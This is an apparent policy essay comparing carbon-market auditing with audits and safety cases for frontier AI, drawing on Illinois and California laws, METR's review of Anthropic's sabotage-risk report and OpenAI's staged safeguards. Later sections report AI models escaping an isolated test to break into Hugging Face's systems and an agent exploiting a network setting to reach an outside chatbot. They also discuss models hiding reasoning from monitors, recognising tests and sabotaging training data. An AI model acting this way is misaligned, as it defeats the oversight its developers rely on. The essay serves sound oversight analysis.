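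The Supervisory Body approved two new cookstove methods that same October. In *New Rules, Old Questions*, Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026) doubt that better accounting will be enough, because families may gather dead wood or crop waste instead of cutting trees, and may keep using the old stove. These concerns are reasonable, although metering can partly address the second.

The Myanmar project received its credits months before the UN approved the new methods, so it is weak evidence against them. National Sustainability News' *UN issues first carbon credits under Paris* reports that the project had also gone through the old mechanism. But it is good evidence for the narrower complaint that credits from an old project can be issued under a new market's name before the market's stricter rules have had much effect.

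Supporters point to Calyx's forecast of fewer credits and to its view that VM0048 projects could earn a BBB rating, which Calyx had never considered possible for this type of project. They can also cite BeZero's finding that buyers pay more for higher-rated credits. This evidence consists of predictions and prices rather than measured emission reductions, and both agencies sell ratings. Still, a baseline from a shared map seems unlikely to be worse on average than one the seller picked from several options.

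Researchers can test that baseline without waiting for more VM0048 credits. Verra publishes a version of its risk maps in one-hectare squares, so anyone can compare the clearing a map predicted for unprotected forest with the clearing satellites have since recorded there. If unprotected forest in an area mapped as high-risk is being cleared at half the predicted rate, nearby projects are probably still getting too many credits.

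## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

Illinois is the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028. Like Verra, it lets the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Most of the other rules and pledges made in 2026 are voluntary or unfinished, so lawmakers can still change the terms before many audits take place.

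### The rules so far

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. The audit requirement covers AI developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

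The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for this, but the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive files on company premises. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

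California has prepared for AI audits but does not require them. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The framework is voluntary, according to the press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, although a CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that audits are now compulsory. The governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry must be fully running by January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

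In 2025, a California legislative committee added mandatory audits to SB 53, the state's transparency bill for frontier AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The final law doesn't include the audit requirement.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could keep it just by signing a contract with an auditor.

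The European Union goes further in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The company runs that search itself, so the second exception could become a loophole unless EU officials check how hard the company looked.

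On 7 December 2026, a California legislator introduced AB 1, which would stop AI companies from choosing their own auditors. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to AI developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session does not start in earnest until January 2027, so the bill may change considerably.

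| Rule or pledge | Must anyone have an audit? | Who picks the auditor? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The company | Audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company, if it wants an audit | SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies have promised to hire an auditor | The company | Voluntary, with a deadline for hiring only |
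| EU code of practice | Signatories, with two exceptions | The company | In use |
| California AB 1 | Yes, by evaluators inside the company | The state | Proposed |

### What an AI auditor gets to see

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors had the same access as ordinary users. They could send prompts to a model and read the answers, but few could study its inner workings or the company's records. Under private contracts, AI developers could strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessor published. Some companies mentioned outside assessors in their reports without naming them.

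The assessments were also one-off and focused on what a model could do. Assessors rarely looked at the company's management or the safeguards around the model.

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in length, access and cost.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
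| 2 | Months | Test logs, safety documents, past incidents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

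The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at level 1. It recommends that level as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It acknowledges that its cost figures are very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they may benefit if auditing grows, though the paper is frank about what a cheap audit would miss.

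An audit can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the test.
- Two components are safe separately but dangerous together.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the model itself easy to steal.

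The first resembles leakage in the carbon market, since a company whose audits covered only public products might keep its riskiest models for internal use. Illinois partly guards against this by requiring companies to assess the risks of using their models internally as well. But its auditors check compliance with the law, so an auditor could presumably complete an audit without testing a model.

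Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors agreed on methods. The most visible changes since then have been legal, but pressure for common standards has also grown. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. The same month, California's governor asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside companies and define an adequate audit. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports AB 1, describes the bill as putting the administration's recommendations into law.

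### When one client is a third of the business

The Illinois rules on pay prevent the crudest conflict of interest, a fee that depends on the audit's outcome. But an AI developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the following year. Giles and Coglianese identified auditors' fear of losing future work as a cause of lenient carbon audits.

Auditors' fear of losing a client could be stronger in AI than in carbon markets because AI has so few clients. Suppose an AI auditor's only clients are three of the six companies in the White House accord, and each pays it $1 million. If it loses one of them over a strict report, it loses a third of its revenue. A carbon auditor with 100 clients paying equal fees would lose 1%. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients.

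For now, though, a company that drops a strict auditor may also struggle to find another. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors tend to lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers often lack formal audit experience. Outsiders would also probably notice the change of auditor. This protection for strict auditors will weaken as more firms enter the market, although the market needs more firms for other reasons.

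Some evaluators avoid the pressure that comes with fees by refusing payment from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says it has not accepted payment from these companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. METR still depends on the companies for access.

Donors could probably afford to fund more of this work. Six level 2 audits would cost at least $6 million a year, a modest sum for a large foundation. However, a legal duty to have an audit shouldn't depend on whether a foundation renews its grant. A company could also reasonably object to an auditor whose funders want the company to fail.

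Brundage and colleagues want other payment models "urgently explored", and their level 3 requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Illinois already charges large AI developers a proportional fee to cover the cost of administering its law. With an amendment, the state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. A $1 million audit would cost a company at the revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue, so expense is a weak objection to a common fund.

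California's AB 1 would adopt half of the Gujarat design, the assignment of auditors. Its evaluators would also learn far more about a company than an auditor who visits once a year. But they could start to see problems the way the company's staff do, especially if they hope to work there later. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry in either direction. Regular rotation would also help, but each new evaluator would need months to understand the company's systems, so evaluators could stay for two or three years while a second team checks a sample of their work.

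### A standard that the client writes

Changing who pays the auditor would not help much if the auditor has to apply a weak standard. Most of the bad rainforest credits came from baselines that the rules allowed, and AI auditors could face a similar problem. When SB 53 was before her committee in 2025, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. Illinois copied much of SB 53.

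Each large AI developer in Illinois must publish a framework that explains which risks the company considers catastrophic, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and met the law's other requirements.

Suppose two companies worry that their models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The first promises extra safeguards if its model raises amateurs' success rate in a laboratory exercise by at least 10 percentage points. The second promises "appropriate" safeguards if its model provides "substantial" help. Both models raise the success rate by 15 points. The first company has to add safeguards, and its auditor can easily tell whether it did. The second can argue that 15 points isn't substantial, and its auditor has little basis for disagreeing. The company that made the clearer promise has therefore taken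 the greater legal risk, which gives every company a reason to be vague.

The 15 points also depend on a baseline. The company has to compare amateurs who use its model with amateurs who don't, and it can decide which tools the second group may use. If that group has an older chatbot instead of a search engine, the new model will probably appear to add less. An AI auditor who checked only the arithmetic would miss this problem, just as carbon auditors could approve a deforestation forecast based on a badly chosen region.

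AI developers have more freedom to set their own rules than the rainforest projects did. A project developer had to choose a methodology that Verra had approved, while an AI developer writes its own framework and can revise it at any time, as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days. Some flexibility is sensible because knowledge of the risks changes quickly, but a company could also use it to relax a rule it is about to break.

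The law does set some limits. A framework has to cover cybersecurity and internal governance, for example, and it must describe how the company incorporates national, international and industry standards, though describing this is easier than meeting the standards. All the frameworks are public, so researchers can compare them and embarrass a company whose promises are unusually weak. Public pressure may work better on a few famous companies than it did on thousands of carbon projects.

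The law also limits which harms count. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident involving certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A company could comply even if its chatbot encouraged many separate users to harm themselves. Brundage and colleagues would include such harms in an audit.

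They also want auditors to choose their own tests and criteria instead of accepting the company's. This would fix much of the problem with client-written standards, but it would also leave auditors more room for self-serving bias. If Illinois gave auditors this freedom, it would have a stronger reason to stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

### What happened when New York required audits

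An audit is additional, in the carbon market's sense, if the company behaves differently because of it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems that AI developers fixed before releasing their models. This is encouraging, but the companies' own staff might have found some of the problems in time. The testers were also public employees, so the example is weak evidence about auditors whom the companies pay.

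New York City has tried a mandate, for a much simpler kind of AI. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer or the tool's seller hires the auditor. The main measure is a ratio:

*impact ratio = share of one group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group*

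If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audits. Only 18 had published an audit report, and only 13 had posted the required notice for applicants. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that hasn't published an audit might therefore be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool didn't count.

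Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it, and then nobody would see the score. Published audits can therefore make the tools in use look much better than they are.

The city did little to find the missing audits. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reports that the city's consumer protection agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

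Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer, so the law may have improved some tools before their first audit. The evidence against it is about participation, which should be higher in Illinois. The state's revenue and computing power tests leave companies less room to exempt themselves, and it will have only a handful to watch. A company also can't withhold the whole report because it dislikes the findings.

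The penalties are a weaker point. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about the price of one level 2 audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that expects a disastrous report might decide it is cheaper to skip the audit, although it would also have to explain the missing report to customers and the press.

Voluntary audits are also open to adverse selection, as the wind farm credits were. Brundage and colleagues warn that careful companies could bear the cost of auditing while the riskiest avoided scrutiny. The White House accord reduces this problem by including several leading competitors, but any of them could choose an undemanding audit and still claim it kept its promise.

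### An annual report on a changing system

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose an auditor finishes testing a model on 1 March and delivers its report on 1 April, and the company publishes a redacted copy on 1 May. The findings are two months old when they are published. If the next audit follows the same schedule a year later, they will be fourteen months old before new findings replace them, and a company that makes one important change a month will have made fourteen changes since the testing ended.

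More frequent full audits would be expensive and repeat a lot of work. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking the parts that change fastest more often instead. An auditor might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each new model when the company releases it, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. The auditor would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

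The lapse gives the company a reason to keep the auditor informed. The Paris Agreement's carbon rules similarly treat stored carbon as lost if a project fails to report on it. Under an ordinary annual audit, a company that says nothing about a risky change can keep showing customers last year's report.

Illinois requires some updates between audits. AI developers must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. But the developers write these documents themselves, and an auditor may not examine them until months later. The annual audit is better suited to checking internal controls, which change more slowly than models do.

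### Evidence that outsiders cannot recheck

Outside researchers used public files to expose most of the bad carbon credits, but they will have much less information under Illinois's AI law. The public receives a redacted report, as do the state agency that administers the law and the attorney general, who alone can enforce it. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could presumably demand the full version during an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate.

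A complete report could explain how to defeat a safeguard or steal a model, which justifies keeping it from the public but not from the official who enforces the law. Brundage and colleagues think regulators should receive the full report in some cases. Illinois could make that change cheaply, provided the state can store such reports securely.

Companies also decide much of what the public learns about accidents. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, and that much of the information about AI systems escaping control came from voluntary disclosures. AB 1 would require companies to report such incidents within 24 hours. Auditors could then compare a company's internal records with what it had told the state.

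AI tests have one big advantage over carbon baselines, because a second team can often repeat them on a saved copy of the model. Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and reports that it answered 20. A second team that repeats a random 200 should find about four answers, with some variation because models don't always respond the same way. If it finds 20, the first auditor needs to explain the difference.

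This would resemble the backchecks in Gujarat. The company would have to preserve the exact version that the auditor tested and let the second team use it. Repeating the tests would not check harder judgements, such as whether the auditor chose the right 1,000 requests. At Level 2, auditors already repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and the auditor's work needs the same kind of check.

Government institutes are natural candidates to recheck a sample of audits, because they already test models before release and don't earn fees from the companies. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or move fast enough to carry out most AI audits. That seems right for full audits, but rechecking a few takes far fewer people. The institutes would need a legal right to recheck, because a company could otherwise refuse access after an embarrassing result.

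### The case for letting companies pay

Financial auditing is the best argument against completely abandoning the auditee-pays model. Public companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors rely on those accounts. After the Enron scandal, the United States kept this arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors and punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

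Some evidence suggests that inspections help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that didn't. The auditors who could expect an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries also differed in other ways, but clients paid the auditors in both groups, so better oversight seems to improve audits even when clients still pay for them.

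Company payment also has practical advantages. AI developers have plenty of money, and private auditors can pay the salaries that scarce specialists expect. A company may share more with a firm it has chosen and trusts than with one the state assigns. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing keeps the government from controlling every part of AI oversight. That concern is reasonable when the same government may buy the models for its military, though a state could assign private auditors without employing them.

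Financial auditors work under conditions that AI auditors don't have yet. They apply accounting standards that their clients didn't write, and they can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds. Investors who lose money can sometimes sue the auditors, but the Illinois law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. The law also sets few requirements for who may act as an auditor, mainly "demonstrated competence" and financial independence.

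Even with these protections, financial auditing has what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. The gap could be wider in AI, where a level 1 auditor largely takes the company's word and can't detect deliberate concealment. A company could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent safety audit, and most customers would greatly overestimate what the audit showed. Printing the assurance level and its limits on the first page of every published report would help.

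If Illinois keeps letting AI companies pay their own auditors, it should at least create an inspector with the power to see full reports, repeat some of the tests and ban bad auditors. California's registry might eventually support that kind of oversight, but it doesn't have to be fully running until a year after the first Illinois audits begin.

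## Safety cases for AI models

An auditor under the Illinois law mainly checks whether a company has followed the framework it wrote. A safety case requires more from the company, which must make a claim about its model's safety and use evidence to argue for it.

### One claim, five assumptions

Suppose an AI developer wants to release a chatbot but worries that it could help amateurs make a dangerous virus. The developer claims that the chatbot is safe to release because it can't give them meaningful help. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an "inability" argument. As evidence, the developer cites a laboratory trial in which amateurs who used the chatbot did no better than amateurs who didn't.

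The trial supports the claim only if several assumptions hold:

1. The volunteers were about as capable as the people who might misuse the chatbot.
2. The volunteers without the chatbot had the tools that such people already have.
3. The trial was large enough to detect a dangerous improvement.
4. The chatbot showed its full abilities during the trial.
5. The public will get the same chatbot, with the same tools and safeguards.

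If the developer is 95% sure of each assumption, and the five are independent, the chance that they all hold is:

*0.95^5 = 77%*

If a safety case needs five independent assumptions to hold, and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer can be only about 77% sure of the whole argument. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99% sure of each assumption. If the assumptions are not independent, 95% confidence in each would give a total between 75%, if no two could fail together, and 95%, if they always failed together.

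The 77% measures confidence in the argument, and the chatbot may be harmless even if the argument fails. A bigger problem is that the 95% figures are judgements by a company that wants to release its product. If a neutral expert would put each assumption at 85%, the combined figure falls to 44%. A ten-point overestimate is hard to spot in any one judgement, but repeated across all the assumptions, it can make an argument that probably fails look likely to hold.

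*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* expects decision makers to benefit from knowing the main sources of doubt as well as the level of confidence. Knowing both seems more useful than knowing only the confidence percentage. If most of the doubt concerns the size of the trial, for example, the company can pay for a larger one.

### Help compared with what?

Whether help is "meaningful" depends on the baseline. Many AI companies rely on marginal risk, the increase in risk over a chosen baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they don't all choose the same baseline.

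*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading chatbots with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet without chatbots.

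| Result | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Finished the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Finished the cell culture task, counting only regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

A company could quote the first row as evidence that chatbots add nothing, and a critic could quote the third, the only one with a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues had limited their own choice by registering the measure in the first row as their main one before the trial.

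But the first row is weak evidence of safety, because only nine people finished all three tasks. The result is compatible with chatbots doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range still included no effect. West and colleagues were strict with offset sellers when they counted statistically insignificant forest results as zero, but the same convention favours the AI developer in a safety case, because the developer hopes to find no effect.

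The type of test matters too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy on biology problems done on a screen from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory trial is closer to the harm itself, so it should count for more. However, it tested models from mid-2025, and AI developers have since released much more capable ones.

Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The chatbots would probably have looked more useful if the comparison group had been limited to textbooks. Hong and colleagues didn't include a group with an older or rival model, so their results can't show how much a new model adds beyond what the others already provide.

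This choice can change the verdict. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that raises amateurs' success rate by at least 10 percentage points, and that 55% of amateurs succeed with the internet alone.

| | Success rate | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 63% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Second model | 71% | 8 points | 16 points |
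| Third model | 79% | 8 points | 24 points |

The company never has to add the safeguards if it compares each model with the last one, but it has to add them for the second model if it compares each model with the internet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the comparison with earlier models a "slippery slope". According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most companies' frameworks compare new models with existing AI. Like the sellers of rainforest credits who picked their own reference regions, these companies can follow their rules and still get a misleading result.

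There is still a good argument for comparing a model with its rivals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, adds little risk if it only offers capabilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Withholding it would protect almost nobody. This argument is strongest when the rival is also open-weight, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker when the rival runs on a company's servers, because the company could still fix or withdraw it.

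*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies compare their models with rivals' models and include those they expect rivals to release, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Companies should therefore publish both a comparison with rivals, which helps to decide whether one release matters, and a comparison with the internet, which shows how far the total risk has risen.

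### What the filter really stopped

The developer might instead admit that its chatbot could help, and argue that a filter makes it safe. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests, and the chatbot answers 50 without the filter and 10 with it, so the filter stopped 40. If the developer credits the filter with all 990 requests that went unanswered, it overstates the filter's effect by a factor of about 25.

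Measuring what difference a filter makes is the additionality problem from the wind farms, but it is much easier to solve. The developer can switch off the filter and send the same requests again, whereas nobody could rerun history to find out whether an Indian company would have built its wind farm without credits. However, the developer can't easily learn from a fixed list of requests how well the filter would work against a determined attacker who keeps trying new ones.

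Companies don't always provide this kind of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for pairing dangerous abilities with safeguards without risk modelling to show that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. The credit a company gives its safeguards can determine whether it releases a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

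### What METR found in Anthropic's argument

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave three main reasons:

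- Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion but disputed parts of its argument. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, read the unredacted report, an internal critique and unpublished test data. It also sent Anthropic written questions and spoke to staff.

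One of those questions revealed an error. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring systems check it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. A reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have approved an argument that relied on a doubtful claim.

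METR remained unconvinced on three significant points. It thought Opus 4 might hide bad motives without needing to reason about them in writing. It found that Anthropic hadn't explained how difficult it would be for the model to carry out some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of future models. And it thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had behaved normally in tests.

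Unlike a forest, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Backchecks like those in Gujarat could therefore confirm a misleading result, because the model may also recognise the repeated test. Evidence from real use is a better check, but it is available only after people have started using the model.

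METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To test the company's answers, it arranged private interviews with employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one by the time it published.

The review process improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic could read the review before publication but didn't change it. Anthropic later said it largely agreed with METR and with its internal critics. The process will face a harder test when the reviewer thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees.

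### How long a safety case lasts

A safety case can be sound at first but fail later if the company changes the model or an attacker finds a new way around the safeguards, much as forest carbon credits failed when the trees behind them burned in California. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. Its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get past its safeguards, and anyone can weaken those safeguards by training the model further.

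Evidence that a model is safe can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought that very expensive extra software, such as a system that runs the model 1,000 times and takes a vote, might let it complete hour-long programming tasks reliably. METR doubted that this would make Opus 4 dangerous, but the same software could matter more for a model that is closer to being dangerous.

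Companies can't repeat months of risk assessment after every small change to a model, so the EU's code of practice lets them do less for a model that is "similarly safe" to a reference model, which has generally been through the full assessment already. Broadly, the company must expect the new model to introduce no materially different ways of causing harm, and must know of no difference between the two models that is likely to raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities.

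This is a sensible way to save effort, but it gives companies a reason not to look hard for differences. A quick test may also miss a new ability it wasn't designed to measure. Companies should keep comparing new models with the one that had the full assessment. If each model becomes the reference for the next, small differences can add up, as they did in the example with the internet and three chatbots.

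Anthropic's pilot report similarly covered future models within a stated scope. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within that scope, partly because of unpublished details about how it differed from the original model. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on a later model, Opus 4.6, because it expected the company to update the public version. METR promised a new review if any further changes affected its opinion.

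METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that its conclusions apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so not to Claude Mythos Preview. METR put this limit in a footnote, but readers need it, so it belongs on the first page.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, set out three stages for handling a model: research, staff use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

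These stages fit the problem of expiring evidence because each new stage changes what the model can access. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how the safeguards change too. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Once staff use the model, it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or hold back the release.

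Isolation had recently failed at OpenAI. In July its models escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

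A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have failed on both occasions. In September a second layer of protection caught the problem, which is a good reason to have several. But a company should be careful about multiplying the layers' miss rates, because the layers may share a weakness. Four layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would let only one in 10,000 through if they failed independently, but could let through close to one in ten if the same weakness affected them all, just as one drought can lead to fires in many insured forests.

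OpenAI's reviews also remain largely internal. Its own safety group may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release. This is useful, but it is a narrower job than challenging the whole argument for releasing a model.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows what can go wrong when the people writing a safety case already believe its conclusion. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in the reconnaissance aircraft, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

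The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In the inquiry's view, a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss (extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

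Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told engineers that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case had not been properly dealt with, including the fatal one. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He described military safety cases in general as "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argued that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", but he considered the method invaluable when used properly.

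Anthropic and OpenAI avoid one problem with the Nimrod safety case, because people who know the models write the arguments. The assumption that a system is "safe anyway" is harder to avoid. METR drew some reassurance about Opus 4 from experience with previous models. That was reasonable for a model with limited abilities, especially since METR had other evidence, but earlier models' good records will be weaker evidence of safety as new models become more capable.

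Hiring an independent adviser does not guarantee a sound safety case either. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a defence ministry team drew up the Nimrod safety case, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* notes that they had the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

### Giving critics something to attack

Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who observed that safety cases often lack someone with the skills to challenge their assumptions. One remedy is to assign critics whose job is to find flaws. Anthropic gave this job to METR and to its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The internal team can probably get information faster, while METR has less to fear from annoying Anthropic's managers. Critics also need enough time. Anthropic released the pilot report before settling all disagreements because it considered the subject urgent.

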